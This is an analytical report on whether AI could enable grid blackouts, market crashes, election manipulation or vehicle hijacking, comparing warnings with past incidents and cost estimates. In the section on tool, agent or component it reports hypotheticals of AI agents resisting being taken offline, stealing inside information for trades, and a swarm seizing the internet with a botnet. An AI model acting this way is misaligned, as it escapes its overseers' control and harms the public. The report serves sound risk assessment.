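# Could AI manipulate elections, crash stock markets, black out power grids or hijack vehicles? The evidence on feasibility

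## What is claimed, and what each harm would require

People who warn about highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) often list manipulated elections, disrupted stock markets, failed power grids and hijacked vehicles among its possible harms, alongside engineered disease and nuclear war. They mostly have in mind large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then converse, write software and operate other programs. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot later withdraw it or watch how people use it. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, for instance by running code and choosing the next step based on the result.

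Warnings tend to group the four harms together, though they have little in common as engineering problems. Blackouts follow from physics, stock prices depend on what traders are willing to pay, and election results depend on a count that officials can usually repeat.

### The four claims

The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is an undated introduction from a think tank founded in 2014. It argues that a laptop crash is a nuisance, but an AI system that controls a car, an automated trading system or a power grid has to do what its owners want. It also suggests that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would need only an internet connection to outsmart financial markets and manipulate human leaders.

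The clearest claim about elections comes from *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024), written for the same institute. Campaigns already use AI to choose which voters to approach. Eisenpress expects later systems to help write party platforms and influence the choice of candidates, and predicts that parties that use AI well will beat those that do not. Most of this is lawful campaigning and fairly different from what people usually mean by manipulation.

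In *Where will AI strike first?*, a March article for The Spectator, Thomas (2026) treats a market meltdown as the favourite among pessimists. In his scenario, trading systems that learned from the same data interpret an ambiguous headline the same way and all sell at once, and human traders join in. When many traders buy or sell together because they react alike, it is called herding. The scenario depends on the systems sharing their training data, but Thomas gives no source for that premise. He considers a failure of driverless cars less likely but still plausible. In that scenario, a software update goes out overnight, and by morning hundreds of identical vehicles in cities across a continent are misreading the same road situation.

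The grid appears most often in the warnings of September 2026, usually under the broader heading of infrastructure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, of 9 September, said a rogue AI might in theory cripple humanity's infrastructure with a massive cyberattack, but that today's systems are not there yet. A few days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave the figure as billions and said such a takeover could mean hacks into electrical grids,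 water or transport systems and banks. The reporters added those examples; the sentence they were paraphrasing names only the internet. However, Amodei had mentioned financial systems and critical infrastructure in an essay of June 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Biological risks may soon follow*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explicitly named the grid, transport systems and financial markets as things AI systems could attack, in remarks to the New York Post relayed by 24sata's *Scenarij sudnjeg dana*.

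None of these statements describes how the attack would work. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month in protest at the pace of development, conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. Some sceptical analysts in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) complained that warnings of a society-wide attack are typically vague hypotheticals.

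### Tool, agent or component

Part of the vagueness comes from conflating three ways AI could be involved in the harm. Axios and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* both distinguished people weaponising AI from people losing control of it. The Hindustan Times article also counted the loss of power grids or financial systems to cyberattack among the catastrophes short of extinction. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) adds systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of complex systems, even if nobody misuses it. These risks matter a good deal for grids, markets and vehicles.

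A human attacker can choose the aim and use AI for skill, speed or labour. The Week's *AI* describes a hypothetical in which terrorists or dictators use it to shut down markets, grids and water supplies. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves with AI than without it. A state intelligence service that already employs the right specialists may gain little, while a small criminal group might gain a lot. In *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, Russell rated human misuse the higher risk for the next year or two.

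The AI could also act as an agent, without anyone telling it to do harm. Russell's example in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* is a set of AI systems that shut down American air traffic control for several weeks and then resist attempts to take them offline. This would require everything a human attacker would need, plus an AI that chooses to do it by itself. Some cases fall between tool and agent, because a person sets the goal and the AI chooses a criminal way to reach it. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview for the Estonian public broadcaster, Russell describes people telling their agents to make money and the agents stealing inside information to trade on, which could crash the global economy.

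Finally, AI can be a deployed component whose own failure does the damage. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* tells a fictional story about this, set in July 2028. A minor bug hits a company that manages internet traffic. Its customers' agents respond by starting up servers at other cloud firms, whose own agents mistake the rush of requests for a cyberattack and restrict traffic. Businesses fall back on computers in their own buildings, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of driverless vehicles lose their connection and pull over, trapping ambulances. Small investors' trading agents chase the resulting price swings until the authorities close every market. There is no attacker in the story, and every agent does what its owner installed it to do. The essay acknowledges that experts could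 quibble with the details. The jump in electricity demand is perhaps the least plausible step, since much of the computing has only moved from one building to another. The essay also argues that this role gets so little attention because organisations will pay for protection against attackers, whereas preventing a system-wide accident is a job for governments.

Evidence about one role does not apply to the others. For example, a test in which a model breaks into a simulated company is not evidence of whether a thousand identical cars will misread the same junction.

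### How a grid stays up, and how it fails

The generators on a large grid turn in step, at a speed that gives the current a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The wires store almost no energy, so power stations and batteries must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. If demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators give up some of their energy to cover the gap and slow down, which lowers the frequency. Automatic controls correct small imbalances within seconds, and operators keep generating capacity in reserve for larger ones. If the frequency keeps falling, protective equipment cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

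Similar equipment protects each line, transformer and generator. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency, and when the reading leaves the safe range, it opens a large switch to disconnect the equipment. This prevents damage to a line, but the power it was carrying shifts at once to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. In a cascading blackout, the failure spreads because each part that trips overloads or unbalances others. Operators try to run the system so that losing any single large part won't start a cascade.

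Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines, as distinct from office networks. It includes the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches a machine or valve according to sensor readings. An intruder who reads a utility's e-mail has not necessarily reached its OT. An intruder who reaches the OT and opens switches may cause an outage that lasts only until crews close them again, by hand if necessary. Wrecked transformers are far worse, because replacements for the largest can take a year or more to arrive. Since outages differ in both length and the number of people affected, this report compares them in person-days without power. One person-day is one person without electricity for one day, so a six-hour outage affecting a million people comes to 250,000 person-days.

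### How orders become prices

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share, and the price people quote is that of the last trade. Suppose buyers are offering $50.00 for 300 shares, $49.90 for another 200 and $49.50 for 500 more. Someone then sells 800 shares at whatever price is available. The sale uses up the first two offers and part of the third, and the price falls by 1% to $49.50, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. If worried buyers withdraw their offers, the same sale pushes the price down much further. In this way, fast automated selling can cause a flash crash, a steep fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. Eisenpress and Thomas both cite the best-known case, in 2010, as a precedent.

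Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far too fast. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Single shares have narrower limits and shorter pauses. A halt gives people time to check whether a headline is true and whether prices have become cheap. It cannot help if the bad news is real, and it does not cover every market.

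### Votes, and the minds of voters

"Manipulating an election" can mean changing the count or changing how people vote. The two have almost nothing in common technically.

To change the count, an attacker has to get past a procedure in which officials check each voter against a register, the voter marks a ballot, people or scanning machines count it, and officials add up the local totals and certify the result. Britain and Germany count parliamentary ballots by hand. Most American voters use paper ballots that scanners read, in elections run by thousands of separate local authorities. Officials can go back to the paper ballots to check the result. In a risk-limiting audit, they check a random sample by hand, and take a larger sample when the race is closer, so that a wrong result has only a small, known chance of escaping correction. Altering the scanners' software would leave the paper ballots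 unchanged. An attack on the voter register, or on the website that reports early results, is easier to imagine, but it would be more likely to cause delay and distrust than a false winner.

Changing minds needs no break-in at all. Researchers describe the result with two quantities. The persuasion effect is the change in support, in percentage points, that a message causes compared with a control group that did not receive it. Exposure is whether a voter meets the message in the first place. As a first approximation:

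shift in the vote = share of voters exposed × persuasion effect × share of the effect that lasts until polling day

If a message moves its audience by 4 points but reaches only 5% of voters, it shifts the electorate as a whole by 0.2 points, or by 0.1 if half the effect has faded when people vote. Rival campaigns can buy the same tools, which may cancel much of the advantage that Eisenpress expects.

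An influence operation is covert persuasion, a coordinated effort to shift public opinion under false identities. It may use deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, recordings or videos of things that did not happen) or only ordinary text.

### What a car receives over the network

A connected car has a mobile-phone modem that receives maps, entertainment, software updates from the manufacturer and commands from the owner's app, such as unlocking the doors. Dozens of small computers inside the car control the brakes, steering and engine over an internal network, and a barrier should stop the entertainment system from sending them commands. Hijacking, in the strict sense, means reaching those controls from outside the car. Unlocking a car or tracking its position is much easier, and headline writers do not always distinguish these from hijacking.

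A driverless car makes its steering decisions on board, using cameras and other sensors, so there is normally no remote steering control for an attacker to take over. Its operator sends trip assignments, map changes, updates and advice from remote staff when the car cannot interpret a situation. If a fault occurs or the connection fails, the car usually pulls over or stops. This is sensible for one car, but a whole fleet stopping in the same minute can block traffic, which is how ambulances are stranded in the 2028 story. An attack or an accidental error would reach many cars at once through the servers and updates they share.

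### Access, effect, scale, duration, intent

Each claim can be split into four questions: can the attacker get in, does the action have the intended effect, does it reach large scale, and does it last? The answer to all four must be yes for a catastrophe to happen, but warnings are often based on a yes to only one.

| Harm | Access | Effect | Scale | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | Entry to a utility's OT, beyond its office network | Switches open or machines break | The outage spreads past one utility's area | Crews cannot simply switch the power back on |
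| Market disruption | A trading account, or a false story that traders believe | Prices move sharply | The whole market falls, not one share | Prices stay down after the halt |
| False election count | Entry to voting or tallying systems | Recorded totals change | Enough votes change to alter the winner | The error survives audit and recount |
| Swayed voters | Exposure to the message | Support shifts compared with a control group | The shift exceeds the margin | The effect lasts until polling day |
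| Vehicle hijack | Entry to the car or the maker's servers | Cars stop, move or misjudge the road | A fleet is affected, not one car | Owners cannot quickly restore the software |

For a deployed component the access question answers itself, because the owner has already let the AI in.

The answers also vary in strength. "Possible in principle" means only that no known barrier rules the harm out, and most of the September 2026 warnings belong here. "Shown in a laboratory" covers experiments on volunteers, in simulated markets and on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people test attack and defence. These experiments often establish what an AI could do once it had access, but not whether it could get access, because the researchers put the model inside the network or the message in front of the reader. "Done once" means done against a real target, perhaps with the help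 of a weakness that other targets lack. "Done at scale" means done against many targets, or against one large enough to cause the kind of damage the warnings describe.

A fifth, separate question is whether anyone, or any AI, would want to cause the harm. A government able to black out a rival's cities may hold back for fear of retaliation, and a criminal gang generally earns more from ransom than from causing a blackout. An AI agent's intent depends on the goals that result from its training and instructions. A failing component can cause harm without any intent. The role of intent makes the historical record harder to interpret, because a disaster may not have happened either because nobody can cause it or because nobody able to cause it has wanted to yet. If intruders spend months in a utility's control network and leave the switches alone, they have demonstrated access, but whether they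 could have caused a blackout remains unknown.

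## Grid attacks, market crashes and car hacks that did not need AI

By the end of 2015, when language models could not yet write a working program, hackers had blacked out part of Ukraine, knocked 1% off American share prices with one false message and taken over a moving car. Those attacks are the baseline for judging how much AI adds to what attackers can do. Accidents belong in the comparison too, because they show how far a failure can spread once it starts.

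### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened switches at dozens of substations run by three Ukrainian electricity distributors, causing the first blackout that investigators publicly attributed to a cyberattack. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a US government alert of February 2016. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) gives a figure of more than 230,000 people, but the true number of people was probably higher than either figure because a customer is usually a household or a business. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored supply within one to six hours. The attackers had also disabled some control equipment, and the distributors ran parts of their networks manually for months afterwards.

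A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv that was carrying about a fifth of the city's consumption. Engineers restored it manually in a little over an hour. In 2015 people had operated the switches themselves, but this time the attackers used malicious software that could send the commands on its own. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that they also tried to disable protective equipment, so that engineers would damage the substation while restoring power, but failed because of errors in their own software. If he is right, experienced state hackers have tried to cause lasting physical damage to a grid and did not succeed.

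### Poland, December 2025

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowy and very cold weather, did not cut off any customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concluded in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* that a single group had struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

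At the wind and solar farms, the intruders reached the operational technology (OT) and wrecked controllers that the grid companies used to monitor and control the sites. The companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5% of the national total.

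Suspicious activity at the large heat plant went back to March, although investigators could not confirm that the same people were behind all of it. On the day of the attack, the hackers released a program designed to destroy data. Security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. Within hours the hackers tried a modified version, which also failed.

In August 2026 the same team disclosed another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped its steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began restoring the equipment at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers had entered through a wind farm, which, according to The Record's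 *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, had no relationship with the plant beyond a shared communications network. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant's operators assumed that one of them had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information.

Politicians have given conflicting accounts of what the attack could have done. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said 500,000 people would have lost electricity had the attacks succeeded, according to Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026). British ministers repeated the figure in July 2026, in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, when they attributed the attack to Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB. But The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*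 describes a threat to half a million people's heating, and CERT Polska's January report gives a number of that size only for the large plant's heat customers. The electricity claim may be a garbled version of the heat figure or rest on analysis that the Polish government has not published. The digital affairs minister said the country had come "very close to a blackout", according to Notes from Poland, but Tusk told reporters that a system-wide blackout was "never on the table", according to Polskie Radio. The engineering analysis supports Tusk on this point, though half a million people losing heating in a snowstorm would still have been an emergency.

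CERT Polska concluded that a language model had likely written part of the data-destroying script used at the manufacturing company, because that part had a different style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments. The script's method of destroying data appears to have been chosen for speed, but it was significantly slower than overwriting the whole file. The manufacturer was an opportunistic target with no link to the energy sites. CERT Polska reported no similar signs of AI in the software from the energy attacks, so the Polish case belongs in the baseline of attacks that did not need AI.

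### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. A joint US and Canadian task force looked for sabotage and found none. Its final report, of April 2004, traced the start to northern Ohio. Early that afternoon, the local utility's alarm software stopped working, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Their load shifted to other lines until a further failure set off a cascading blackout, which spread in about seven minutes and shut down more than 500 generating units.

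Most customers had power again within about a day, but parts of the United States waited four days, and Ontario had rolling cuts for more than a week. Estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, well below the $100 billion cost of a blackout that some analysts have tried to model. Reliability standards had been largely voluntary until Congress responded in 2005 by providing for mandatory ones.

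Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected some 60 million people, according to Euronews' *Power returns after massive blackout in Spain and Portugal as fallout continues* (2025). Excessive voltage caused it, which had never happened before on a European grid. Voltage is a little like pressure in a water pipe, and generators disconnect themselves when it gets too high. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage. Generators can limit it by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work.

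ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by 49 specialists convened by the association of European grid operators, gives a second-by-second account of the collapse. In the half hour before it, operators had damped unusual swings in the flow of power, but their measures also raised the voltage. Some conventional power stations were not absorbing as much reactive power as the rules required, and many wind and solar plants did not adjust to voltage at all. Operators had to manually connect the equipment that lowers voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58% of it was in use.

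At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces one second after that. Each group that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused the next group to disconnect. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Automatic systems cut off blocks of customers, but that defence is designed for power shortages and could not correct excess voltage.

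Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest. The Spanish government assigned more than 75 people in six teams to investigate a possible cyberattack. La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025) reports that they found no evidence of one, though they did find security weaknesses that someone might exploit in future.

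| Event | Origin | People affected | Time to restore | Person-days without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Attack | 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | At most 170,000 |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Attack | Perhaps 600,000 | Just over 1 hour | About 30,000 |
| Poland, 2025 | Attack | None | No outage for customers | 0 |
| North America, 2003 | Accident | 50 million | Mostly about a day, up to 4 days in the US | 25 to 50 million |
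| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Accident | 60 million | 12 hours in Portugal, over 15 in Spain | 15 to 35 million |

The figures in the last column are rough estimates, based on two or three people per customer in 2015 and a fifth of Kyiv's three million residents in 2016. They also allow for the gradual return of supply after the two accidents. Large errors in these assumptions would not change the conclusion, because all three attacks together come to about 1% of the figure for the Iberian blackout.

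The Spanish collapse began with the loss of about 2,000 megawatts, not hugely more than the 1,200 affected by the attack in Poland. But Spain was short of voltage control that day, while Poland had enough reserve to lose every affected farm. The size of the first loss is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the blackout, and an attack that would be harmless one week might cause harm when the grid is in worse condition.

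### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share indices fell by 5 or 6% in a few minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. It begins with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 pm the total value of offers to buy the E-Mini had dropped by more than half since early morning.

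At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, though the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

At first, some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. From 2:41 they started to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading counted as volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster. If trading rises from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 because the same contracts are changing hands twice,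 a rule to sell 9% of volume raises sales from 4,500 a minute to 9,000, although nobody new wants to buy.

By 2:45, offers to buy were worth only $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers came back and the price began to climb.

Individual shares were hit harder. Many trading firms had stopped their own systems because the prices looked wrong, so orders to sell were matched with token offers that nobody had expected to honour. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Late data added to the confusion, with New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues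 report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). By 3:00 most prices were back to sensible levels. The exchanges cancelled the absurd trades, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

Researchers still disagree about how much to blame the large sell order. Within a day of the regulators' report, CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the order was less than 9% of volume while it was running, and that over half of it was sold as the market was rising again. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, argued that trouble had been building for hours. Their measure of one-sided trading rose to extreme levels before the crash, and they took this as a sign that the firms that normally stand ready to buy were losing money and about to leave. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated the measure in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* and found that it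 peaked only after the crash, which would make it useless as a warning. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, used data that identified each trader and found that high-frequency firms traded in much the same way during the fall as on the preceding days. On this view, the firms did not start the crash, but a market that depended on them had little capacity to absorb a big sale.

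In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini market on many days, including the day of the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) drew on simulations and judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. The dispute bears on AI because the best-known precedent for a machine-made crash could have been an accident or partly the work of one dishonest man. The programs involved were not intelligent in any interesting sense. They followed simple rules that made one another's effects worse, which is the situation Thomas imagines with AI traders.

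### Knight Capital, a false tweet and the safeguards

In late July 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, the first orders of the morning reactivated old code on the eighth, and in about 45 minutes the system made some four million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC later found that the prices of 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for most of the trading in them. Staff first tried a repair that spread the problem to the other servers, and then stopped the system. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue by investors within days and merged with a competitor the next year, but the wider market barely moved.

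On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1%, a paper loss that Reuters calculated at $136.5 billion, but recovered within minutes as the AP and the White House denied the story. The Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The lie was short-lived partly because it was easy to check and involved one of the most watched buildings in the world.

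Regulators tightened the rules after each of the two trading failures. In June 2010 they introduced pauses for single shares, and they later banned the token offers that had produced trades at a penny. Since 2013, a share can trade only within a band around its recent average price, and if it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Market-wide circuit breakers existed in 2010, but the first required a fall of 10%, which the market did not reach, so regulators later lowered that threshold to 7%. Another rule, in force since 2011, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The SEC fined Knight $12 million because its checks were inadequate.

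These safeguards have worked well but not perfectly. During turbulent trading on 24 August 2015, the single-share rule triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it harder to price funds that hold many shares. In March 2020, the 7% threshold halted the whole market on four days. Trading restarted in good order each time, though shares kept falling that month because of the pandemic.

### The Jeep takeover of 2015

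In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway near St Louis from about ten miles away. The driver, Wired journalist Andy Greenberg, had agreed to the experiment without knowing exactly what they would do. They ran the wipers and the radio, then cut the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working and the car slowed down in traffic. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes. They could steer the car only in reverse.

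Three days after Greenberg's article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update. The cars' mobile network had already blocked the route the researchers used, which protected vehicles whose owners never installed the update. The manufacturer said it knew of no injuries. Regulators took longer, but under a United Nations rule, carmakers must now manage cybersecurity to sell new models in Europe and several other markets.

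This was hijacking in the strict sense, though of one car at a time, and nobody tried it on a fleet. The shared network made a large attack conceivable, but it also let one company block the attack route to every car at once.

### Break-ins, damage and accidents

In these cases, attackers seem to get in often, seldom do large and lasting damage, and cause less harm than accidents. It is hard to dispute that they often get into grids, given more than 30 sites in a single campaign. They have seldom caused large and lasting power cuts, but in both Ukraine and Poland they left some control equipment beyond quick repair.

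The comparison with accidents is weaker than the table suggests. Accidents can happen on any grid at any time, whereas governments have publicly described only a few serious attempts to cause a blackout by computer. Two of the three attacks in the table caused blackouts, but that probably overstates the success rate, because utilities seldom announce attempts that failed early. The division into attacks and accidents is not entirely reliable either. The incident at the smaller Polish plant would have been recorded as a contractor's error if the national team had not found the date suspicious. The classification of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts is more reliable because investigators spent months on each.

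In markets, the answer depends on what counts as harm. The false tweet wiped out almost 300 times as much value as Knight lost, but the market recovered within minutes, while Knight's loss was permanent. NotPetya is a clear counterexample from outside the four harms. The Russian military released this malicious software against Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. It cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, as much as the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout in the United States. NotPetya destroyed data on ordinary office computers, which did not require understanding how a substation works.

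Since October 2022, Russia has caused much larger blackouts in Ukraine with missiles and drones than it ever did by hacking, which suggests that a state at war finds explosives more dependable. A criminal gang or an AI agent without missiles would not have that choice.

The reasons these attacks fell short are the most useful details for judging how much AI could help attackers. Some failed through poor preparation. CERT Polska thinks the intruders at the smaller Polish plant could not reach certain machines because they had not finished studying the network, and Slowik attributes the Kyiv attack's shortfall mainly to faulty code. An AI that did this work faster and more carefully could prevent such failures, and it could let a small group run the kind of campaign that has so far taken a state many months. Spare generating capacity also limited the damage, as did staff who could close a switch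 or reload a controller by hand. Better software would not remove those obstacles, although an attacker who struck many utilities at once might leave them short of crews.

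## Calculations of what a catastrophic blackout would take

No cyberattack has come close to causing a catastrophic blackout, so estimates of what one would take rely on arithmetic and simulation. The most direct attempt is *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote in July 2026 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He assumes an attack that does $100 billion in economic damage and calculates the blackout it would require.

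OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the same figure. Its safety policy covers AI capabilities that could lead to more than $100 billion in damage, while a Californian law sets its threshold at $1 billion (Halstead and Righetti 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a companion GovAI report). A developer whose model crosses such a threshold should add safeguards, which may be expensive and make the model less useful. So it matters whether anybody could do $100 billion of damage through the grid.

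According to van der Merwe, the $100 billion scenario would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. He examined two ways attackers could do this: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering a cascading blackout and then keeping the power off. Neither has a single narrow technical obstacle that an AI could remove to make the rest easy. Attackers seem to be limited by their capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. He concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it.

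### The price of a day without power

A hundred million people without electricity for seven days is 700 million person-days. Dividing $100 billion by that gives about $143 per person-day.

Other evidence suggests that $143 per person-day is about right. The security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group estimate that cutting off 100,000 customers would cause nearly $39 million of damage a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. That is about $390 per customer, or about $156 per person if a customer represents two and a half people. At $143 per person-day, the 2003 blackout would have cost $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion, roughly in line with the American estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion. The United States produces about $240 worth of goods and services per person per day, so $143 implies that a blackout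 destroys about 60% of normal output.

Cold weather can make a blackout far more costly than this calculation predicts. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, about 4.5 million homes and businesses were without power at the peak, some of them for up to four days. That is roughly 45 million person-days at most, or $6.4 billion at $143 each. But the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the freeze and the outages together. The freeze would have done some of that damage even with the power on, but many pipes burst because the houses had no heating. The estimates of economic damage also leave out the 246 deaths that the state attributed to the storm. An attacker who struck during a severe freeze might cause $100 billion in damage by cutting power to far fewer than 100 million people.

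### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused an outage of roughly three hours, according to *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026). Assuming two and a half people for each of the 225,000 customers, about 560,000 people lost power for an eighth of a day, or about 70,000 person-days. GovAI's scenario is 10,000 times larger.

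The result does not depend much on the assumptions. At the upper limit of 170,000 person-days for Ukraine, the factor would fall to 4,100. If each customer were a single person, the factor would be 25,000. Both round to four orders of magnitude.

| Event | Person-days without power | Multiple of Ukraine 2015 | Cost at $143 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 70,000 | 1 | $10 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 15 to 35 million | 210 to 500 | $2 billion to $5 billion |
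| North America, 2003 | 25 to 50 million | 360 to 710 | $3.6 billion to $7.2 billion |
| A $10 billion attack | 70 million | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| GovAI's $100 billion attack | 700 million | 10,000 | $100 billion |

A more recent attack might have been larger than the one in Ukraine. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that US Cyber Command turned power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 to support the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro. If it had blacked out all of Caracas, about three million people, for six hours, that would be 750,000 person-days without power. GovAI's scenario would still be more than 900 times larger.

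The factor measures the gap in results and is a poor guide to the gap in effort. An attacker would not have to do 10,000 times the work of the intruders in Ukraine, because a cascading outage spreads largely on its own. The accidental blackouts of 2003 and 2025 affected tens of millions of people, so GovAI's scenario is unprecedented mainly in its duration. It would leave twice as many people without power as the 2003 blackout did, for about seven times as long.

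### Why Lloyd's arrived at a larger sum

In July 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which hackers damage power stations in the north-eastern United States. According to Insurance Journal, the scenario leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without power, and insurers could face more than $70 billion in claims. *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*, a news report from the time, puts the total cost at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. These totals are 2.4 to 10 times GovAI's figure, which covers slightly fewer people.

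In the middle one of the Lloyd's scenario's three versions, people go without power for a total of about 710 million person-days, almost exactly the same as in GovAI's calculation. Half the power returns within three days and 90% within 21, and the total assumes that supply comes back steadily, which leaves the average person without power for between seven and eight days. At $143 per person per day, much longer blackouts would be needed to reach Lloyd's loss figures. A loss of $243 billion, or about $2,600 for each of the 93 million people, would mean 18 days in which nobody had any power, and $1 trillion would mean 75.

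Another part of the gap comes from which economic losses are counted. In the middle version, direct losses are $130 billion, or $183 per person-day (about $250 at 2026 prices). Including effects on the wider economy over the following five years raises the total to $544 billion. If those effects are counted, a person-day costs about $765, and $100 billion of damage requires only 130 million person-days, or 19 million people without power for a week. This is still nearly 2,000 times what happened in Ukraine.

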